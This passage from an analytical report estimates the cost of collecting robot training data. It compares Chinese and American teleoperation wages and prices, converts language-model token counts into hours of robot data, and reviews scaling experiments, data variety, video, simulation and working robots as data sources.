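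Local governments also buy the robots. Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?* puts their orders for data-collection robots above 1 billion yuan in 2025, enough for about 3,200 machines at Leju's price. It also cites a count of more than 50 data centres for humanoid robots, running or planned, with over half already in use. Data collection brought in 44.94% of the revenue from Leju's humanoid in 2025. The buyers listed in Leju's filing include municipal development companies and a state research institute.

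An operator with a free building and free robots mainly pays for wages. Even in the original single-station estimate, wages are only 265 to 416 yuan per recorded hour, well under the market price. Subsidised centres could therefore sell data for less than it costs to produce, although no published accounts show that they do. If public funding ended, prices might rise, unless the centres were by then using their robots more of the time.

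### Prices, pay and staffing in the United States

American robotics relies more on venture capital (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and its data companies publish even less about their costs. Encord, a San Francisco startup, charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for training data, according to a June 2026 Los Angeles Times story in the Miami Herald, *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*. Encord's typical price may be much lower, and it's unclear what a customer gets for each hour.

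The story describes an Encord collector who can spend eight hours making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee hundreds of times. After each pour, he tips the coffee back into the pot by hand, and he deletes the attempts that spill. The story doesn't include the length of a pour or the number of deleted attempts, so the hours he records in a day can't be calculated.

Pay is better documented, mainly through job adverts. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops AI models for controlling robots, offered operators $25 an hour plus benefits. It ran three eight-hour shifts a day, with targets for volume and quality. Tesla offered up to $48 an hour in 2024 for collectors in motion-capture suits (Fortune, 2024). Applicants had to be able to walk for more than seven hours a day and be between 5 feet 7 and 5 feet 11, so the job isn't typical. *San Francisco startup offered $20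 an hour to walk robot dogs* (Compton, 2026) covers easier work, steering a robot through the streets rather than handling objects.

Some stations need two people. In a job advert (ResumeGeni, *Robot Teleoperator*, 2026), the engineering company FS Studio assigned each robot an operator and a second person to watch the cameras and reset the scene. It planned to staff six robots per shift, which takes 12 people.

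Lower-paid workers abroad operate some of the robots in the United States. Tutor Intelligence has 100 robots at a site in Massachusetts, and people in Mexico and the Philippines operate many of them over the internet. Only ten of its remote operators are in Boston. Encord also expects to move some remote operation to cheaper places.

At the published $25 wage, the cost formula gives an American production cost of roughly $144 per recorded hour with one person per station and $253 with two. These figures include Zhang and colleagues' 45% for supervision and review, and keep the earlier values of 3 for k, $5 for equipment and $20 for processing. Only the wage and the staffing come from American factories. The yield comes from ALOHA, and a factory that changes scenes often could have a much lower one.

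### The two countries compared

| Teleoperation | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wage per collector hour | $3.10–3.80 | $25 in one advert; up to $48 at Tesla in 2024 |
| Wages per recorded hour, with k at 3 and one collector | $9–11 | $75 |
| Labour and robot per recorded hour, from a station's observed output | $109–131, or $19–24 if clips last 59 seconds | no published output |
| Vendors' selling price per hour | $74–147 | up to $1,000 from one vendor |

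American collectors earn about seven times as much as Chinese ones, and it is probably a coincidence that Encord's top price is also about seven times the top Chinese price. At equal yields, the wage difference adds only about $65 to the cost of a recorded hour, while the top prices differ by more than $850. Even if each recorded hour took 13 hours of work, wages would explain only about a third of the price difference. Encord's top price may apply to unusually difficult tasks, and it may include building a new scene or a large profit. Free premises and publicly funded robots may also lower Chinese prices.

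The comparison is even weaker for egocentric video, because there is no reliable American figure to compare with China's 40 to 50 yuan. The Los Angeles Times' *Why people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) reported that by March 2026 hundreds of people in Los Angeles were filming their chores for pay. For teleoperation, the most useful missing number is how many minutes of accepted data an American station produces in a shift.

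## The cost of a robot dataset on the scale of language-model training

At current Chinese prices, collecting a teleoperated robot dataset as large as a language model's training text would cost between $300 million and $180 billion. Differences in the hourly price account for only a factor of two in that range. The rest arises because researchers have not agreed on a rate for converting tokens of text into hours of movement.

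### Converting tokens into hours

The number of tokens in an hour of robot data depends on how developers encode the images and joint positions, whereas they broadly agree on how to split text into tokens. Much of the recording is also repetitive. Two camera frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a model learns little from the second.

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a robotics blog post, allows for this repetition by assuming ten frames a second with only one useful token in each. At that rate, the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, correspond to about 56 million hours. Encoding an image takes hundreds of tokens, and if 100 of them were useful, the total would be about 560,000 hours.

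Another approach is to measure text by the time a person would need to speak it. In Cheng's *After mass production, Agibot shifts focus to architecture and ecosystem* (2026), Yao Maoqing, a partner at AgiBot, estimates that GPT-5's training text would take ten billion hours to speak. He assumes 100 trillion tokens, 0.75 words per token and 150 words per minute, but these inputs give 8.3 billion hours. The 100 trillion may also be high, since Potter puts the training text of the largest models at tens of trillions of tokens.

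The table converts 15 trillion tokens into hours in four ways and prices each result at 500 to 1,000 yuan per hour, the range of market quotes for teleoperation in China.

| Conversion | Tokens per second | Hours | Cost of teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking, 150 words a minute | 3.3 | 1.25 billion | $92–184 billion |
| Reading, 240 words a minute | 5.3 | 781 million | $57–115 billion |
| Ten frames a second, one useful token each | 10 | 417 million | $31–61 billion |
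| Ten frames a second, 100 useful tokens each | 1,000 | 4.2 million | $0.3–0.6 billion |

These rates are based on how fast people speak and read, or on a guess at the number of useful tokens in a frame, not on experiments measuring how much a robot learns from an hour of data.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

In the best-known version of the comparison, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Science Robotics, 2025).

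He cites a social-media post for the conversion and doesn't list the inputs, but a plausible set for text alone gives nearly the same answer:

- 15 trillion tokens × 0.75 words = 11.25 trillion words
- 11.25 trillion words ÷ 240 words a minute = 46.9 billion minutes, or 781 million hours
- 781 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 89,000 years

The number of years is large because it is based on one person reading day and night. A thousand robots recording around the clock would need 89 years to produce the same number of hours, and a million would need about a month.

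Goldberg compares the 100,000 years with the largest teleoperated dataset he knew of, which held about one year of data and took less than a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years. Collection has since become much faster. In August 2026 Maniformer, AgiBot's data subsidiary, announced a dataset of one million hours, or 114 years. Maniformer collected it without robots, so it doesn't fit Goldberg's count, which includes only video that comes with a robot's motion commands.

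### The 100-million-hour estimate

At a Shanghai forum in July 2026, Yao predicted that the industry may need about 100 million hours of data for robots to have their "ChatGPT moment", a much smaller target than his ten billion hours of speech. According to Dong, in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, Yao meant a robot that follows open-ended spoken or written instructions without further training and succeeds at common tasks 70% to 80% of the time.

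Yao is also chairman and chief executive of Maniformer, which sells robot data and has made 20,000 sets of its collection equipment, so his market grows if the industry believes it needs more data. He hasn't published an experiment or calculation that leads to 100 million hours, and his figure varies. Gasgoo's *After 1 Million Hours, Why Are Robots Still "Hungry"?* (2026) quotes him in August as saying "tens of millions, even hundreds of millions" of hours, and calls the number an industry judgement, not an engineering result.

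A lower estimate comes from BrainCo, a Chinese maker of bionic hands. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) reports the company's view that a general robot model needs upwards of 10 million hours and that the world had 500,000 good ones in early 2026. (The article calls this a gap of over 99%, but 500,000 is 5% of 10 million.)

Yao doesn't expect teleoperation to supply most of the 100 million hours. In his interview with Shen in *一亿小时，通往物理AI的涌现时刻*, he described a pyramid with cheap recordings made without robots at the base, teleoperation in the middle and data from working robots at the top. The cost of collecting every hour by teleoperation is therefore an upper bound on the cost of his plan, not a forecast.

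### The price of each target

The table multiplies the Chinese hourly figures by three dataset sizes, at 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Yuan per hour | 10 million hours | 100 million hours | 781 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, selling price: 500–1,000 | $0.7–1.5 billion | $7–15 billion | $57–115 billion |
| Robot-free devices, selling price: 100–200 | $0.15–0.3 billion | $1.5–3 billion | $11–23 billion |
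| Egocentric video with basic labels, production cost: 80–100 | $0.12–0.15 billion | $1.2–1.5 billion | $9–11 billion |
| Robot-free data prepared for training, production cost: 600–800 | $0.9–1.2 billion | $9–12 billion | $69–92 billion |

Yao's comparison implies a smaller saving from collecting data without robots than the market quotes do. He told Shen that robot-free collection usually costs half as much as collection with real robots, and less than a third as much in some settings. At half the teleoperation prices, 100 million hours would cost $3.7–7.4 billion.

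These totals assume today's price would hold for an order hundreds of times larger than anyone has placed. Yao says demand already exceeds supply and few suppliers can reliably deliver even tens of thousands of hours a month. A supplier delivering 100,000 hours a month would need 83 years to reach 100 million.

A project this size could also change production costs. Inside China's Machine put labour and the robot at 740 to 890 yuan per recorded hour for a station that produces 36 minutes of data a day. Starting from that estimate, each of these changes would affect the cost of 100 million hours:

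| Change | Effect on total cost |
|---|---|
| Output rises from 36 to 60 minutes a day | $4.4–5.2 billion lower |
| Robots cost 200,000 yuan instead of 308,100 | $2.4 billion lower |
| Collectors' wages double | $3.9–6.1 billion higher |

Buying in bulk could make the robots cheaper, although a sudden order for hundreds of thousands might push prices up instead. Wages would probably rise, because the project would need as many collectors as robots. A wage increase would add less to the total cost if collectors recorded more data per hour of work. If every three hours of work produced one recorded hour, doubling wages would add only about $1 billion.

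### How many robots and people

A robot that records 36 minutes a day produces 156 hours in a 260-day working year, so collecting 100 million hours in one year would take about 640,000 robots. AgiBot had built 10,000 robots in total by March 2026. The number required depends on each robot's daily output, and reports of that output differ. He He, a vice-president at JD.com's technology arm, recalled that eight hours of work with a robot might yield one usable hour.

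| Recorded time per robot per day | Robots for 100 million hours in a year | Robots for 781 million hours in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 minutes (AgiBot site average) | 3.5 million | 27 million |
| 36 minutes (one AgiBot station, short clips) | 640,000 | 5 million |
| 1 hour (JD.com) | 385,000 | 3 million |
| 3.3 hours (the same AgiBot station, 59-second clips) | 117,000 | 910,000 |

At 200,000 yuan each, 640,000 robots would cost about $19 billion, more than the data would sell for. A three-year project would need a third as many robots, at a cost of about $6 billion. But the dataset would be tied to one kind of robot, which newer models may have replaced by the end of the project.

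Robot-free collection needs far fewer people. About 128,000 people with handheld grippers could record 100 million hours in a year if each met the Shanxi collector's quota of three accepted hours a day.

JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, is trying to organise such a workforce. It is working with the city government of Suqian to collect 10 million hours in two years, according to Rest of World. Residents film their housework, and staff at a care home and a kiwifruit farm wear cameras while they work. JD.com plans to eventually involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers. If all of them took part, each would have to record only 17 hours, so recruiting enough people shouldn't be the main difficulty. Buying the same amount of data at 100 to 200 yuan an hour would cost $150–300 million.

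### What larger datasets have achieved

Several companies already collect robotics data on a scale that was unusual two years ago. Scale AI, an American data company, gathered more than 100,000 hours in a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. The size of a collection doesn't show that the data is useful. Experiments that train robots on increasing amounts of data provide better evidence.

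Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one of these and describe two others, EgoScale and Dyna-2, in *Open-HumanWAM*. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, used handheld grippers like UMI instead of video.

| Study | Type of data | Hours | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | Egocentric video | 20,854 | Robots' dexterous handling of objects |
| Ma, Li and colleagues | Egocentric video | 100 to 50,000 | Success in unfamiliar simulated conditions |
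| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Handheld-gripper recordings | Over 100,000 | Prediction of actions, and success on real robots |
| Dyna-2 | Egocentric video | 1 million | Prediction of robot actions, and success after training on robot data |

Xiaomi's researchers found no clear sign that success on real robots was levelling off. With fewer than 10 hours of demonstrations for each new task, such as packing phones or refilling a printer, their model succeeded in 75% of trials. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model succeeded in 40% with the same amount of task data. But on RoboDojo, a harder simulated test, Xiaomi's model succeeded in only 14% of attempts, which was the best result reported at the time.

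The project also provides a more realistic mix of data for estimating costs. After training on the handheld recordings, Xiaomi used more than 7,200 hours of data from its own robots in homes. At the Chinese market quotes, the handheld data would cost $1.5–2.9 million and the robot data $0.5–1.1 million, so robot data would account for about a quarter of the cost but only 7% of the hours. A dataset of 100 million hours in the same proportions would cost $1.9–3.7 billion. These estimates leave out other robot datasets that Xiaomi added, so the true share of robot data was somewhat higher.

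In simulated tests by Ma, Li and colleagues, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of training hours, so each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of percentage points. But each tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the one before. At 100 to 200 yuan an hour, going from 100,000 hours to 1 million costs $13–26 million, while going from 10 million to 100 million costs $1.3–2.6 billion for a similar gain. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because success rates can't exceed 100%, and no published result covers anything close to 100 million hours.

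The case for scaling is therefore good up to about a million hours and speculative beyond that. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that it is still "very unproven" that human video and teleoperation can produce robots that work in any setting.

### Variety compared with hours

Experiments suggest that adding varied data often helps more than adding similar data. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that robots improved predictably as their training covered more environments and objects. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), Shi, Chen and colleagues tested variety while holding the amount of data constant.

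In one experiment, robots were trained on one of three different tenths of AgiBot World and then on the same demonstrations of four tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich. Robots trained on a random tenth of the dataset's scenarios scored 0.33 out of 1. Those trained on the most relevant tasks scored 0.36, and those trained on episodes sampled from every task scored 0.46, even though fewer of their episodes contained the skills in the test (59%, compared with 71% for the most relevant tasks).

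Ma, Li and colleagues found something similar with human video. Success rose faster when extra hours brought new tasks and scenes than when they came from the same ones. A large dataset can keep adding variety, so variety and volume aren't really alternatives, but the risk is paying for hours that repeat what the dataset already covers.

Some data can make a robot perform worse. Shi and colleagues cite OpenVLA, a robot control model that performed better after its developers removed DROID from the training data. They also found that robots learn less well when collectors work at different speeds, because the data then shows the same movement at several speeds. Correcting for this improved results as much as 2.5 times the pre-training data would have. If the same gain held at much larger scales, which nobody has tested, 40 million hours could be as useful as 100 million. Yao co-wrote the paper,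 so his own research gives a reason to doubt that the number of hours is the right target.

Moving a robot to each new place takes staff time, so an organisation that values variety should spend more of its budget on handheld devices or video, and probably less on mock kitchens inside a data factory.

### Replacing teleoperation with video or simulation

Goldberg doubted in 2025 that internet video could replace much robot data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he thought the problem of recovering precise finger movements from it was unlikely to be solved in the foreseeable future. Results from Ma, Li and colleagues suggest that imprecise estimates of movement are still useful. About 41,000 of their 50,000 hours of data came from internet video, with hand positions estimated by software. In tests with a changed tablecloth and lighting, training on the full set raised real robots'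 success rate on four tasks from 2.5% to 67.5%.

The robots in that test had also trained on robot demonstrations. In a separate experiment, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success on 20 real tasks from 20% to 30.5%, without any extra training for those tasks. That is a useful gain for perhaps $0.5–0.7 million of labelled video, but most attempts still failed. Human video therefore looks useful for reducing the amount of teleoperation but unlikely to replace it.

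Filtering also reduces the usable hours of video. Ma, Li and colleagues started with 104,000 hours and kept 50,000 after removing idle time, unsteady tracking and shots where the hands were hard to see. They kept 98% of one paid, purpose-made collection but only 45% of the free internet video.

Simulation is cheaper still, since a computer can repeat a task without a human collector. According to Goldberg, it works well for walking and flying but is unreliable for handling objects. Contact and friction depend on tiny details of the surfaces, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

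*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives a more optimistic estimate. It starts from 70,000 robot-years, which allows for time when a robot records nothing useful. It then assumes 1,000 robots, and ten years each of simulation and human video for every robot-year. Dividing 70,000 by 1,000, then by ten for simulation and ten again for video, gives 0.7 years. But the simulation and video should be added to the robot data, which makes 21 years of data per robot-year and a collection time of 3.3 years. Even that assumes that a year of simulation is as useful for training as a real one.

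### Robots that earn money while recording

The cost estimate could matter less if robots collected data while doing paid work, because their customers would pay for some or all of it. Goldberg, who co-founded the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, prefers this approach. He reports that its robots collected 22 years of data in four years, or about 193,000 hours, far more than the largest teleoperated dataset he describes. The parcels vary, but the task and surroundings hardly do, so the data is much less varied than a general-purpose robot would need.

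Homes offer more variety, but robots have so far done less useful work in them. Rest of World reported that a customer in Beijing paid 149 yuan for a three-hour visit by a robot from the Chinese company X Square Robot. The robot spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing and another hour arranging shoes, while a human housekeeper did most of the chores. Inside China's Machine assumes that a robot costs 281 yuan a day, so the fee would cover about half the robot's daily cost and leave nothing to pay the housekeeper.

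Robots also have to be fairly good before customers will let them work. Xi Yue, co-founder of the Chinese company Robotera, told Yicai Global in *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) that a robot should reach about 70 out of 100 before deployment and can then improve on the job. Robotera's parcel-handling robots took several months to do so. Yao thinks a general-purpose robot would need 100 million hours of data to reach a similar level, a success rate of about 70%. If he is right, income from working robots would arrive too late to pay for most of that dataset. Ambi avoided this problem by choosing a single job and combining learned skills with conventional engineering, so its robots could bring in income long before they could do other jobs.
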